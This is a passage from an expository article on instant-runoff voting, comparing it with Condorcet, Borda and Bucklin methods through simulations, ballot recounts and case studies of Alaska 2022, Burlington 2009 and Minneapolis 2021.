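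The original 100-voter election shows how this can happen. The median voter is at −0.2. With complete ballots, IRV elects L, 1.1 units from the median, and a Condorcet method elects C, 0.2 units away. Suppose instead that voters rank only candidates within 0.9 units of them. L's and R's supporters no longer rank C, so C loses to R by 38 to 26. R also beats L by 48 to 36. R is now both the IRV winner and the Condorcet winner, 1.2 units from the median.

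### Why the size of the gap varies

The figures below show how much the conclusion depends on the electorate and the number of candidates. Each is the percentage by which the average IRV winner was further from the median than the average Condorcet winner, calculated from the distances that McCune and colleagues report.

| Electorate and candidates | Complete ballots | Only nearby candidates ranked | Nearby ranking, abstention and misjudgment |
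|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps, four candidates | 41% | 3% | 6% |
| Two camps, three candidates | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Three camps, four candidates | 30% | 6% | 8% |
| Three camps, three candidates | 11% | 10% | 3% |

With complete ballots, the gap is larger when there are four candidates and when the electorate has two camps. A fourth candidate creates more ways for IRV and Condorcet methods to elect different winners, and a center squeeze is more likely when few voters are in the middle.

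Incomplete ballots shrink the gap much less in three-candidate elections. This may be partly because voters in the three-candidate model rank anyone within 0.37 of them, compared with 0.26 in the four-candidate model. A voter at −0.3 would therefore rank a candidate at 0 in a field of three but might leave the same candidate off in a field of four. The finding that the gap nearly disappears applies to elections where voters leave moderates off their ballots, not to every election with bullet votes.

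In four-candidate simulations of Michigan with three camps and all three changes in voter behavior, IRV and the Condorcet method chose different candidates in about 35 percent of elections, even though their winners' average distances were similar, at 0.116 for IRV and 0.122 for Condorcet. IRV elected more candidates who were somewhat liberal or in the middle, while the Condorcet method elected more who were somewhat conservative.

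Borda and Bucklin voting often did better than either. With two camps, four candidates and all three changes, Borda or Bucklin had the most moderate winners everywhere except Vermont, where IRV did. These simulations did not include strategic voting.

*A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, by the research company Mathematica, reached a different conclusion about Condorcet methods. Mathematica simulated more than half a million Senate elections using data from another survey, the American National Election Studies, and varied polarization, the number of candidates, the type of primary and how many candidates voters ranked. Condorcet methods consistently outperformed the other rules on a set of measures that included electing centrist and representative winners. Incomplete ballots therefore do not erase the Condorcet advantage in every realistic model.

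If voters ranked every candidate under a Condorcet method, the simulations with complete ballots would be the better guide. McCune and colleagues see no strong reason to expect voters to rank more candidates than they do under IRV, since they often rank only one there despite having no real incentive to. A Condorcet method could even encourage shorter ballots. Candidates on the left and right would have a reason to ask their supporters to rank nobody else, because a candidate in the middle needs second choices from both sides to win.

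## Ballot records: how often it happens in real elections

Some election offices publish every ballot with the voter's identity removed. FairVote's *All RCV Elections in the Bay Area* explains that two California counties release such files, and that anyone can use them to see who would have won if a candidate had dropped out, or how any two candidates would have done one on one. Round-by-round totals don't contain enough information to work out these results.

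Researchers have recounted about 2,000 public elections from the United States, Australia and Scotland. In the American and Australian elections, IRV almost never elected the Borda loser or the Bucklin loser, and it nearly always elected the Condorcet winner. But in about half of the American elections that went past the first round, the winner finished with less than half of all ballots cast.

### The limits of a recount

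A recount under another voting rule uses the ballots as they were cast. If the election had used that rule, voters might have ranked the candidates differently and other people might have run.

Many voters also leave candidates off their ballots, sometimes because the rules limit how many they can rank. Minneapolis, for example, lets voters rank only three candidates, however many are running. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 single-seat elections in which no one had a first-round majority. In 72 of them, the limit prevented voters from giving a complete ranking of the candidates.

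Missing rankings cause the most trouble for Borda scores. Fox and Bruyns, who applied five versions of the Borda count to 421 American elections, describe three ways to score a ballot that ranks only three of five candidates. On a scale where last place earns 1 point, the first method gives the ranked candidates 5, 4 and 3 points and the others nothing. The second gives the ranked candidates 3, 2 and 1, which penalizes the voter for stopping early. The third gives them 5, 4 and 3 and splits the remaining 3 points between the two unranked candidates. Only the third method gives every ballot the same total number of points.

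Small differences in how researchers process the files can matter in close races. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, officials first declared Nick Resnick the winner because of a counting error. After they corrected it, Mike Hutchinson won by 256 votes. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, put Hutchinson's margin over Resnick at 299 on the published ballots. They also found that Pecolia Manigo, who was eliminated first, would have beaten Hutchinson by 46 votes but lost to Resnick by 557, so the election had no Condorcet winner. The two figures for Hutchinson's margin differ by 43 votes, almost as many as the 46 on which that finding depends.

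### How often the winner was the weakest of the last three

The most direct evidence comes from McCune and Wilson, who applied their measures of weakness to 325 Australian, 1,128 Scottish and 401 American elections. The American elections include 27 held by the American Psychological Association, which chooses its officers by ranked ballot.

Their measures apply to three-candidate elections, but only 133 of the American elections, six of the Australian and three of the Scottish had exactly three candidates. For the rest, they ran IRV until three candidates remained and analyzed the ballots at that point. This creates more bullet votes than real three-candidate elections have, because a ballot that ranked several eliminated candidates may include only one of the last three. It also means that "weakest" compares only the last three, so a winner who is the weakest of them may still be stronger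 than everyone eliminated earlier.

The table shows how many times IRV elected the weakest candidate, using the ballots as voters cast them. The three Borda columns differ in the points given to each unranked candidate.

| Elections | Borda loser (1 point) | Borda loser (half a point) | Borda loser (0 points) | Bucklin loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (325) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United States (401) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
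| Scotland (1,128) | 57 | 4 | 10 | 26 |
| Scotland, one candidate per party (1,128) | 13 | 2 | 6 | 16 |

With half a point for each unranked candidate, IRV did not elect the Borda loser in any of the 726 Australian and American elections. With the other two conventions, it elected the Borda loser at most twice in Australia and once in the United States.

#### Filling in the missing rankings

McCune and Wilson also filled in the missing rankings on bullet votes to compare real elections with their models. They assumed that voters who ranked only A would have split their second choices the same way as A's other supporters. If 30 voters rank A, B, C and 20 rank A, C, B, then 100 bullet votes for A become 60 ballots for A, B, C and 40 for A, C, B.

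| Elections | Borda loser | Bucklin loser | Most last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1 (0.31%) | 11 (3.38%) | 19 (5.85%) |
| United States | 1 (0.25%) | 9 (2.24%) | 11 (2.74%) |
| Scotland | 17 (1.51%) | 62 (5.50%) | 101 (8.95%) |
| Scotland, one candidate per party | 16 (1.42%) | 37 (3.28%) | 38 (3.37%) |

IRV elects the Bucklin loser more often on the completed ballots, partly because ballots that had ranked only the winner now rank a rival second. An example with 100 voters shows the effect.

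| Voters | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | A | none |
| 12 | A | B |
| 12 | A | C |
| 18 | B | C |
| 9 | B | none |
| 5 | C | A |
| 10 | C | B |
| 10 | C | none |

C drops out and A beats B 53 to 37. A has 53 first and second places combined, B has 49 and C has 55, so B is the Bucklin loser. Completing the ballots raises these totals to 56 for A, 68 for B and 76 for C. A still wins under IRV but is now the Bucklin loser.

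Whether A is really the weakest candidate depends on what the 24 voters who ranked only A think of B and C. If they find both unacceptable, the completed ballots give B and C support that does not exist. The actual ballots may leave out support from voters who would have ranked more candidates if they had been allowed to or had taken the trouble. Neither set of figures is clearly right, but the figure for the Borda loser is low in both.

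The last column includes some winners few people would call weak. Eight of its 19 Australian winners had more than half of the first-place votes once three candidates remained, so they are not also counted as Bucklin losers.

The model in which every profile is equally likely gave 1.78, 4.99 and 6.38 percent. All three completed figures for American elections are lower than the model's. The Australian figure for last places is close to the model's, and the Scottish figures for the Bucklin loser and for last places are higher.

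### Why the Scottish rates are higher

Most Scottish council elections fill three or four seats by the single transferable vote. McCune and Wilson recounted the ballots as if each election had filled only one seat, so most of the IRV winners in the Scottish data are hypothetical. They think the multi-seat contests probably explain the higher rates.

Parties in these elections often run several candidates, and two from the same party may be among the last three. Suppose P and Q belong to one party and Y to another.

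| Voters | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | Y | none |
| 24 | P | Q |
| 9 | P | none |
| 12 | Q | P |
| 9 | Q | none |

Q drops out with 21 votes, and Y beats P by 46 to 45. Y would also have beaten Q by 46 to 45, so Y is the Condorcet winner. But if a ballot that ranks only one candidate gives the other two a full point each, the 46 voters who ranked only Y give P and Q 46 points each, while the 36 voters who ranked both P and Q give Y none. Y then has the lowest Borda score, with 110 points to P's 133 and Q's 121. With half a point each instead, Q is lowest with 93.5 points and Y has 101.

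To make the Scottish ballots more like those of a single-seat election, McCune and Wilson kept only the candidate with the highest Borda score from each party. This reduced the number of Borda losers elected from 57 to 13 when unranked candidates got a full point, but only from 17 to 16 on completed ballots. Parties running several candidates therefore explain much of the Scottish excess, but not all of it.

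### The exceptions in Australia and the United States

On the ballots as cast, McCune and Wilson found weak winners in only four Australian and American elections, and these had different causes.

In the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill, New South Wales, IRV elected the Borda loser instead of the Condorcet winner. McCune and Wilson interpret this as a center squeeze. In the 2015 election for the state parliamentary seat of Lismore, also in New South Wales, IRV elected the Condorcet winner, who was nevertheless the Borda loser. Each winner is the Borda loser only if every unranked candidate gets a full point, rather than half a point or none.

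In a 2021 city council election in Moab, Utah, IRV elected the Bucklin loser, who was also the Borda loser if unranked candidates receive a full point. McCune and Wilson call this a center squeeze too, but the contest was for more than one seat. The other American case, a 2021 council race in Minneapolis, had no Condorcet winner.

Hunters Hill is therefore the only one of the four that was a single-seat election in which a Condorcet winner lost under IRV to the weakest of the last three candidates. The better-known center squeezes in Burlington and Alaska are not on the list because, in each, the candidate who lost the final round had a lower Borda score than the winner.

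### How often IRV misses the Condorcet winner

Graham-Squire and McCune found a Condorcet winner in 181 of their 182 elections. IRV elected that candidate in all but two, Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022, a failure rate of 1.1 percent. They left out elections with a first-round majority, where IRV always elects the Condorcet winner. They estimated that there were at least 100 of these, and including them would lower the rate to about 0.7 percent or less.

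Todd and Volić studied a larger collection of American elections and found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538. The exceptions were the Minneapolis council race and the Oakland school board election, which took place after most of the elections that Graham-Squire and McCune studied. Todd and Volić also discuss Burlington and Alaska as elections where IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner. If those were the only two such failures, the failure rate was 0.4 percent.

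The two rates differ mainly because of which elections each collection includes.

| Study and country | Elections included | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Graham-Squire and McCune, United States | Single-seat public elections from 2004 to 2022 with no first-round majority | 181 of 182 |
| Todd and Volić, United States | 510 public elections from 2004 to 2024, and 28 by the American Psychological Association | 536 of 538 |
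| Todd and Volić, Australia | State elections in New South Wales and Victoria, and mayoral elections in New South Wales | 328 of 328 |
| Todd and Volić, Scotland | Local council elections, mostly for several seats | 1,056 of 1,070 |

Moab would add another American failure, but Graham-Squire and McCune counted only single-seat elections.

The Australian ballots come from law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos, who wrote *Finding Condorcet* (2024). According to the abstract he posted on Election Law Blog, he reviewed earlier American research and examined almost 200 foreign elections. He concluded that a Condorcet winner almost always exists and that IRV almost always elects that candidate. Later researchers who used his data count between 325 and 328 elections. IRV failed at least once in Australia, in Hunters Hill.

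The largest study is by the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, whose researchers analyzed about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections in 2024 and 2025. Roughly half were political elections, and *Studying RCV methods with real election data* lists 567 from America, 327 from Australia and 1,128 from Scotland. The researchers found that IRV and Condorcet methods agreed on the winner in the overwhelming majority of real elections. They also generated millions of elections from survey data, in which Condorcet methods looked slightly better, but they considered IRV more practical.

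#### Why failures are rare

Morton proved that IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner only if that candidate never gets more than a third of the votes, so a failure requires at least two stronger rivals. Many elections have only one or two strong candidates.

The low overall rate is therefore a poor guide to close races between three strong candidates. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) recounted 521 single-seat elections under different methods and found that the methods disagreed more often as elections came closer to a tie. Failures could be more common than average in a city with regular three-way contests.

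Two failures are also too few for a precise estimate. If the 181 elections were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 4 percent. Even 4 percent is far below the 40 percent in the survey-based simulations by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz.

Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free internet voting service, and only 73.6 percent had a Condorcet winner. The polls that had one averaged nine options and 33 ballots, whereas the American elections averaged five candidates and more than 70,000 voters. Ties between options are much more likely with so few ballots.

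### Winners without a majority of all ballots

In 95 of the 182 elections Graham-Squire and McCune studied, or 52 percent, the winner had less than half of all the ballots cast when two candidates remained. This happened almost 50 times as often as the Condorcet winner losing.

Limits on how many candidates voters could rank are part of the reason winners fell short of a majority. The winner fell short in 57 of the 72 elections where voters could not rank every candidate, but in only 38 of the 110 where they could. Winners who fell short had an average share of 43.9 percent in the first group and 47.7 percent in the second.

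The lowest final-round share for a winner was 24.3 percent of all ballots, in the 2010 election for San Francisco's District 10 supervisor. Among elections where voters could rank every candidate, the lowest was 42.2 percent, in a 2021 Republican primary for the New York City Council.

Graham-Squire and McCune suggest lifting the limits, but they point out that some voters may care about only one or two candidates. If enough voters are indifferent among the rest, a majority of the whole electorate may not support any candidate, and no voting method can change that. They still advise IRV advocates to be more careful about promising majority winners.

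### Come-from-behind wins

The candidate with the most first-place votes usually wins under IRV. Olson's *RCV Election Data* contains 382 files of American ballots, with 15.4 million votes in total, the latest from January 2024. In 20 of the files, or 5.2 percent, IRV elected someone other than the candidate with the most first-place votes. If voters ranked three candidates at random, this would happen 24.5 percent of the time.

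The 2025 mayoral election in St. Paul, Minnesota, is a typical recent example. The incumbent, Melvin Carter, led with about 41 percent of first choices, and Kaohly Her, a state representative, had about 38 percent. The other candidates, who had about a fifth of first choices between them, were eliminated, and Her won by fewer than 2,000 votes. Even if one candidate had received that entire fifth, he or she would have needed second choices from roughly three-quarters of each rival's supporters to beat both Carter and Her one on one, assuming complete ballots.

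The deficit can be larger. In the 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, Pat McCarthy trailed Shawn Bunney by 92,208 votes to 118,690 when three candidates remained, according to Graham-Squire and McCune. The third candidate's ballots then put McCarthy ahead, and she won 136,346 to 132,292.

If the first-choice leader reaches the final round and loses, the winner has beaten that leader one on one, so a come-from-behind winner is not necessarily weak. Electing the first-choice leader does not guarantee a Condorcet winner either. IRV missed the Condorcet winner both in Burlington, where it elected a candidate who had started behind, and in Alaska, where it elected the first-choice leader.

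Come-from-behind wins are more common in Australian federal elections. In 2022, candidates who trailed in first-place votes won 16 of the 151 seats in the House of Representatives, or 10.6 percent. Seven of these winners were independents, seven were from Labor and two were Greens. Fifteen had been second in first-place votes. The other, Stephen Bates of the Greens, won Brisbane after placing third, 11 votes behind Labor.

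Winners sometimes have a much smaller share of first preferences. Andrew Wilkie won Denison with 21.26 percent, and in 1972 Arthur Hewson of the Country Party won the Victorian seat of McMillan with about 16.6 percent, one of the lowest winning shares in any Australian federal election.

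## Case studies: Alaska 2022, Burlington 2009 and Minneapolis 2021

IRV rarely eliminates a candidate who would have beaten each rival one on one, but it did so in Alaska in August 2022 and in Burlington, Vermont, in 2009. In Ward 2 of Minneapolis in 2021, no candidate would have beaten every rival, and IRV elected the one with the fewest first- and second-place rankings among the last three. All three results depended on which of three strong candidates was eliminated first, which was decided by 5,163 votes in Alaska, 427 in Burlington and 79 in Minneapolis.

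### Alaska: last on first choices, ahead of both rivals one on one

Alaska held a special election on August 16, 2022, to replace Don Young, a Republican congressman who had died in office. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, faced two Republicans, Nick Begich and former governor Sarah Palin. A fourth candidate, the independent Al Gross, had withdrawn. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) sorts the 188,582 ballots by first and second choice, leaving out write-in candidates. *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) independently reaches the same totals.

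| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |

No one had a majority of first choices. The two Republicans, Palin and Begich, had 60 percent between them, but Begich was last with 28.5 percent and was eliminated. Half of his ballots went to Palin, 29 percent went to Peltola and 21 percent were exhausted. Palin needed at least 16,827 more of Begich's ballots than Peltola got, but received only 11,586 more. Peltola won by 91,266 votes to 86,026.

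| Head-to-head comparison | Votes | Ballots with no preference |
|---|---|---|
| Begich beats Peltola | 87,859 to 79,451 | 21,272 |
| Begich beats Palin | 101,217 to 63,618 | 23,747 |
| Peltola beats Palin | 91,266 to 86,026 | 11,290 |

Begich was therefore both the plurality loser and the Condorcet winner. About 63 percent of Peltola's voters and 58 percent of Palin's ranked him second. Peltola and Palin both reached the final round, so none of these 81,456 second choices counted.

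Palin was the Condorcet loser, but without her the same ballots would have elected Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune therefore call her a spoiler, meaning a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner. If 2,582 of the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had put Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated, one vote behind him, and Begich would have won.

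Some Palin voters who ranked Begich second could have helped him by staying home, which theorists call a no-show paradox. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that if 6,000 of these voters had not voted, Palin would have dropped out first and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451.

Peltola could also have lost by gaining support. If 6,000 voters who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have fallen to 52,973 first choices, behind Begich, and been eliminated. Peltola would then have lost to Begich by 87,859 to 85,451.

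McCune and Wilson found that they could divide Alaska's state House districts into two groups so that Begich would have won an IRV count in each. They think this is probably because he was the Condorcet winner.

#### Would another voting method have elected Begich?

Plurality voting would also have elected Peltola, who had the most first-choice votes, so IRV did no worse in Alaska than the method it replaced. Clelland used the ballots to estimate the result under two other methods.

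Under approval voting, Begich's total could have ranged from 53,810, if no one approved of a second choice, to 135,266, if everyone who ranked one did. Peltola's range was 75,799 to 94,918. Begich would have passed Peltola once about 35 percent of the voters who ranked a second choice also approved of it, assuming that share was the same for each candidate's voters. That is an average of about 1.25 approvals per ballot, although Clelland puts the threshold at 1.36. In six three-candidate primaries in St. Louis, voters approved of an average of only 1.1 or 1.2 candidates, even though two would advance. Clelland therefore thinks Peltola would probably still have won.

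In STAR voting, voters score each candidate from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff, where each ballot counts for the finalist with the higher score. Clelland concludes that Begich would almost certainly have won, because he would have beaten either rival in the runoff. He would have reached it even if every voter had given 5 stars to their first choice and only 1 to their second, with 350,506 stars to Palin's 326,563.

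### Burlington: third of five, then last of three

In Alaska, the Condorcet winner had the fewest first-place votes. The Condorcet winner in Burlington's 2009 mayoral election placed third in the first round, ahead of two other candidates and the write-ins. The table combines the counts in RCVis' *2009 Burlington mayoral election* and FairVote's *Kiss re-elected by narrow margin*.

| Candidate | First choices | Three left | Final round |
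|---|---|---|---|
| Kurt Wright (Republican) | 2,951 | 3,294 | 4,061 |
| Bob Kiss (Progressive, incumbent) | 2,585 | 2,981 | 4,313 |
| Andy Montroll (Democrat) | 2,063 | 2,554 | out |
| Dan Smith (independent) | 1,306 | out | |
| Write-ins | 36 | out | |
| James Simpson (Green) | 35 | out | |

Smith, Simpson and the write-ins had 1,377 votes between them, fewer than Montroll, so eliminating them together could not change the result. Montroll gained 491 of their ballots, Kiss 396 and Wright 343. This cut Kiss's lead over Montroll from 522 votes to 427, but Montroll was still last of the three and was eliminated. If 214 of the ballots that passed to Kiss had gone to Montroll instead, Kiss would have been eliminated.

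When Montroll was eliminated, 1,332 of his ballots went to Kiss, 767 went to Wright, and 455 were exhausted. Kiss overtook Wright and won by 252 votes, with 51.5 percent of the ballots in the final round and 48.0 percent of all ballots.

In *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose for which it was adopted*, Bristow-Johnson (2023) used Burlington's ballot files to work out how voters ranked the last three candidates.

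| Highest of the three | Montroll next | Kiss next | Wright next | Neither ranked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 1,510 | 495 | – | 1,289 | 3,294 |
| Kiss | 2,043 | – | 370 | 568 | 2,981 |
| Montroll | – | 1,332 | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |

Head to head, Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476, Wright by 4,597 to 3,664 and Smith by 4,570 to 2,997. As in Alaska, the candidate who finished third was the second choice of many of both finalists' supporters, but the count never used those second choices.

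McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, point out that each of Burlington's three leading candidates had a reasonable claim to victory. Wright led on first choices, Kiss won the IRV count, and Montroll was the Condorcet winner and had the highest Borda score. Kiss could also have lost by gaining support. In their example, 750 of Wright's voters switch to Kiss, so Wright finishes last of the three and is eliminated, and Kiss loses to Montroll by about 140 votes.

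Bristow-Johnson's main complaint concerns the 1,510 people who ranked Wright first and Montroll next. By putting Wright first, they helped elect Kiss, whom they liked least of the three. If 371 of them had ranked Montroll first, Wright would have dropped out with 2,923 votes to Montroll's 2,925, and Montroll would have won.

FairVote's *In Defense of IRV* points out that Montroll would have done no better under more familiar rules, since he would have come third under plurality voting and missed a separate runoff between the top two. FairVote campaigns for IRV, but the first-choice totals support this claim. Based on those totals, plurality voting would have elected Wright, who would have lost to both Kiss and Montroll one on one.

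#### Repeal and return

Burlington adopted IRV in 2005 with 64 percent of the vote, used it for mayor in 2006 and 2009, and repealed it on March 2, 2010, by 3,972 votes to 3,669. Wright and his allies led the campaign, and the repeal was not mainly a protest on Montroll's behalf. The local newspaper Seven Days reported that the outcry after 2009 was over the idea that IRV had robbed Wright of victory. The campaign seemed to stall until Burlington Telecom's financial troubles became public. The vote then became partly a referendum on Kiss and his administration.

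Wards 4 and 7 decided the repeal vote. They backed repeal by 2,209 to 1,043, while the other five wards voted to keep IRV by 2,626 to 1,763. In *Lessons from Burlington*, a FairVote commentary, Richie (2010) writes that these two wards were Wright's strongest and had supported IRV in 2005. He is sure that IRV would have survived if either Wright or Montroll had won. No one can test that, but the ward results fit his view that many voters judged IRV by who had won.

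Under the replacement rule, the candidate with the most votes won if they had at least 40 percent. Otherwise, the top two went to a runoff. With the first choices cast in 2009, Wright and Kiss would also have been the final two under this rule.

In March 2021, Burlington voters approved bringing back the ranked ballot for city council elections by 64 to 36 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Burlington, Vermont, voters approve a measure March 2 to use ranked-choice voting*. Governor Phil Scott let the change become law in 2022 without signing it. In a letter to lawmakers reported by Seven Days, he wrote that the 2009 election had "yielded flawed results."

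In March 2023, 64.4 percent of voters approved extending instant-runoff voting to elections for mayor, school commissioners and ward election officers, and the change became law in May, again without the governor's signature. The city charter (Vermont Legislature, *Election to be by ballot; method of election; runoff elections*) requires an instant-runoff count when no one has a majority of first choices. It has no provision to protect a Condorcet winner from elimination, so the 2009 ballots would elect Kiss again.

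### Minneapolis: every leading candidate loses to another

In the November 2021 election for Minneapolis's Ward 2 council seat, the incumbent, Cam Gordon of the Green Party, faced Robin Wonsley Worlobah, a Democratic Socialist, and Yusra Arab, whom Sahan Journal (2021) described as a centrist. Two other candidates, Tom Anderson and Guy Gaskin, were much weaker. The City of Minneapolis' *2021 Council Ward 2 Round Results Summary* (2021) gives the count.

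| Candidate | First choices | Three left | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlobah | 2,763 | 2,879 | 4,056 |
| Arab | 2,719 | 3,236 | 4,037 |
| Gordon | 2,508 | 2,800 | out |
| Anderson | 982 | out | |
| Gaskin | 546 | out | |
| Write-ins | 9 | out | |
| Exhausted ballots | 0 | 612 | 1,434 |

Worlobah led narrowly on first choices, but Arab gained the most from the first eliminations and moved ahead. Gordon was then last, 79 votes behind Worlobah, and was eliminated. Worlobah received 1,177 of his ballots and Arab received 801, so Worlobah won by 19 votes. A recount reduced the margin to 13 votes, 4,055 to 4,042.

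McCune and McCune give the rankings of the last three candidates.

| Highest of the three | Arab next | Gordon next | Worlobah next | Neither ranked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | – | 908 | 756 | 1,572 | 3,236 |
| Worlobah | 1,088 | 1,299 | – | 492 | 2,879 |
| Gordon | 801 | – | 1,177 | 822 | 2,800 |

From these totals, Worlobah beats Arab by 4,056 to 4,037, Arab beats Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, and Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635. These results form a Condorcet cycle, in which each candidate loses to one of the others, so IRV did not reject a candidate who could beat everyone.

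Worlobah is nevertheless the Bucklin loser.

| Candidate | First places | Second places | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | 3,236 | 1,889 | 5,125 |
| Gordon | 2,800 | 2,207 | 5,007 |
| Worlobah | 2,879 | 1,933 | 4,812 |

Worlobah was between Gordon and Arab in both first-place and second-place votes, but she had the lowest combined total. Gordon had fewer first places than she did but more second places, and Arab had slightly fewer second places but many more first places.

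On Borda scores, the result depends entirely on how many points each unranked candidate gets.

| Points for each unranked candidate | Arab | Gordon | Worlobah |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,361 | 7,807 | 7,691 |
| Half a point | 9,018 | 8,839 | 8,888 |
| One point | 9,675 | 9,871 | 10,085 |

Worlobah finishes last if unranked candidates get no points and first if they each get a full point. The full point helps her most because 2,394 voters ranked only Arab or only Gordon among the three, while 1,314 ranked only Worlobah or only Gordon and so left off Arab.

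Arab, who lost, could have won with fewer first-place votes. If 80 voters who ranked her first and Gordon second had reversed the two, Worlobah would have been last by one vote, and Arab would then have beaten Gordon by 4,244 to 4,179. Arab would also have won both parts of the ward if precincts 1 and 5 had been counted separately from the other nine. She would have beaten Gordon by 944 to 939 in precincts 1 and 5, and Worlobah by 3,153 to 3,141 in the rest.

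### Two center squeezes and one cycle

In both Alaska and Burlington, IRV eliminated the Condorcet winner and then elected whichever of the remaining two candidates more voters preferred. Bristow-Johnson proposes replacing IRV with the bottom-two runoff, which would have changed both results. It would have eliminated Palin instead of Begich in Alaska and Kiss instead of Montroll in Burlington, and Begich and Montroll would then have won their final rounds.

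In Minneapolis the same rule would have eliminated Worlobah, who loses to Gordon, and elected Arab, who beats Gordon. But voters preferred Worlobah to Arab by 19 votes, so this result would also have gone against a majority. This is unavoidable in a cycle, because every candidate loses to another head-to-head.

Condorcet methods resolve cycles in different ways. Minimax, for example, elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. If defeats are measured by the number of votes on the winning side, Worlobah wins, because only 3,708 voters preferred Gordon to her. If they are measured by margin, Arab wins, because she lost by only 19 votes. Todd and Volić report that minimax and two other established Condorcet methods elect Worlobah, while their own method, BallotRank, elects Arab.

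### How much depends on the candidates voters left off

A ballot that ranks only Palin does not count for either side in the comparison between Begich and Peltola. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) says that a majority of voters preferred Begich to Peltola, but he had a majority only of the voters who ranked at least one of the two. This leaves open whether the other voters, if they also had a preference, could have reversed the result.

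The table gives the share of these missing preferences that the trailing candidate would have needed. The last column gives the share that candidate received among voters with the same first choice who did rank one of the two.

| Head-to-head result | Lead | Ballots with no preference | Share needed to reverse it | Share among similar voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich over Peltola | 8,408 | 21,272 | over 69.8% | 9.7% |
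| Montroll over Kiss | 588 | 1,289 | over 72.8% | 24.7% |
| Arab over Gordon | 225 | 492 | over 72.9% | 54.4% |
| Gordon over Worlobah | 73 | 1,572 | over 52.3% | 45.4% |
| Worlobah over Arab | 19 | 822 | over 51.2% | 40.5% |

Begich in Alaska and Montroll in Burlington appear to have been the Condorcet winners, even allowing for incomplete ballots. To beat Begich head to head, Peltola would have needed the support of about 70 percent of the people who ranked only Palin, but fewer than 10 percent of Palin's other voters preferred Peltola to Begich. Begich's lead over Palin and Montroll's lead over Wright were each larger than the number of ballots with no preference between the two candidates, so those ballots could not have reversed either result.

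The Minneapolis cycle is much less certain. Worlobah would have been the Condorcet winner if just over half of those who ranked only Arab had preferred Worlobah to Gordon. Arab would have been the Condorcet winner if just over half of those who ranked only Gordon had preferred Arab to Worlobah. Gordon would have needed nearly three-quarters of those who ranked only Worlobah to prefer him to Arab.

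Some of these voters may have been unable to express a preference because Minneapolis limited ballots to three rankings. Anyone who ranked both Anderson and Gaskin could rank only one of the three leading candidates.

Completing the ballots by McCune and Wilson's method raises Begich's share against Peltola from 52.5 to 56.8 percent and Montroll's against Kiss from 53.9 to 57.0 percent. The Minneapolis cycle remains. Arab's lead over Gordon narrows to about 182 votes, while Gordon's lead over Worlobah widens to about 217 and Worlobah's over Arab to about 175. But Arab replaces Worlobah as the Bucklin loser, with about 5,682 first and second places, against 6,015 for Worlobah and 6,133 for Gordon. Worlobah was therefore the weakest candidate by this measure only if leaving a candidate off a ballot means withholding support from them.

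### Would voters have done the same in a two-person race?

Even a complete set of rankings records only what voters wanted on the day of a three-way contest. In a two-candidate race, the campaign would have been different, and some voters might have stayed home.

Begich's lead over Peltola depended on the 34,049 people who ranked Palin first and him second. If about a quarter of them had not voted in a race without Palin, and everyone else had voted as they ranked, Peltola would have won. Montroll's lead over Kiss would have held unless about 39 percent of the 1,510 people who ranked Wright first and Montroll next had stayed home, a larger share than in Alaska. In Minneapolis, two of the three leads were under 100 votes, so small changes in turnout could have changed who beat whom.

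Strategic voting seems to be a smaller problem for interpreting these rankings, at least in Alaska. The same three candidates ran again in November 2022, with a fourth who received less than 2 percent of the vote. By then, Palin's supporters had good evidence that Begich was the stronger Republican against Peltola. According to Graham-Squire and McCune, Palin still received about 5,000 more votes than Begich, and few voters seemed to have changed their rankings for strategic reasons. This suggests that most voters had ranked the candidates in their real order of preference.

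The November election also limits what one can conclude from August. Peltola gained enough support to become the Condorcet winner, and she beat Palin by a wider margin. Graham-Squire and McCune think higher turnout was the most likely reason. Begich led Peltola head-to-head on the ballots cast in August, but a different set of voters preferred Peltola in November.

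## Survey experiments: how voters judge a winner who did not lead on first choices

Voters do not always accept a winner who trailed on first choices. In a survey experiment modeled on a 2018 congressional race in Maine, Americans were much less satisfied with a come-from-behind win under instant-runoff voting than with one in a separate runoff. They did not mind a plurality winner who lacked a majority.

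### The Maine race

In November 2018, Maine's 2nd Congressional District held the country's first general election for Congress under IRV. The Republican incumbent, Bruce Poliquin, had 46 percent of first choices and led the Democrat, Jared Golden, by about 2,000 votes. Michigan Public (2018) reported that Golden overtook him with second and third choices from supporters of two independents, Tiffany Bond and Will Hoar.

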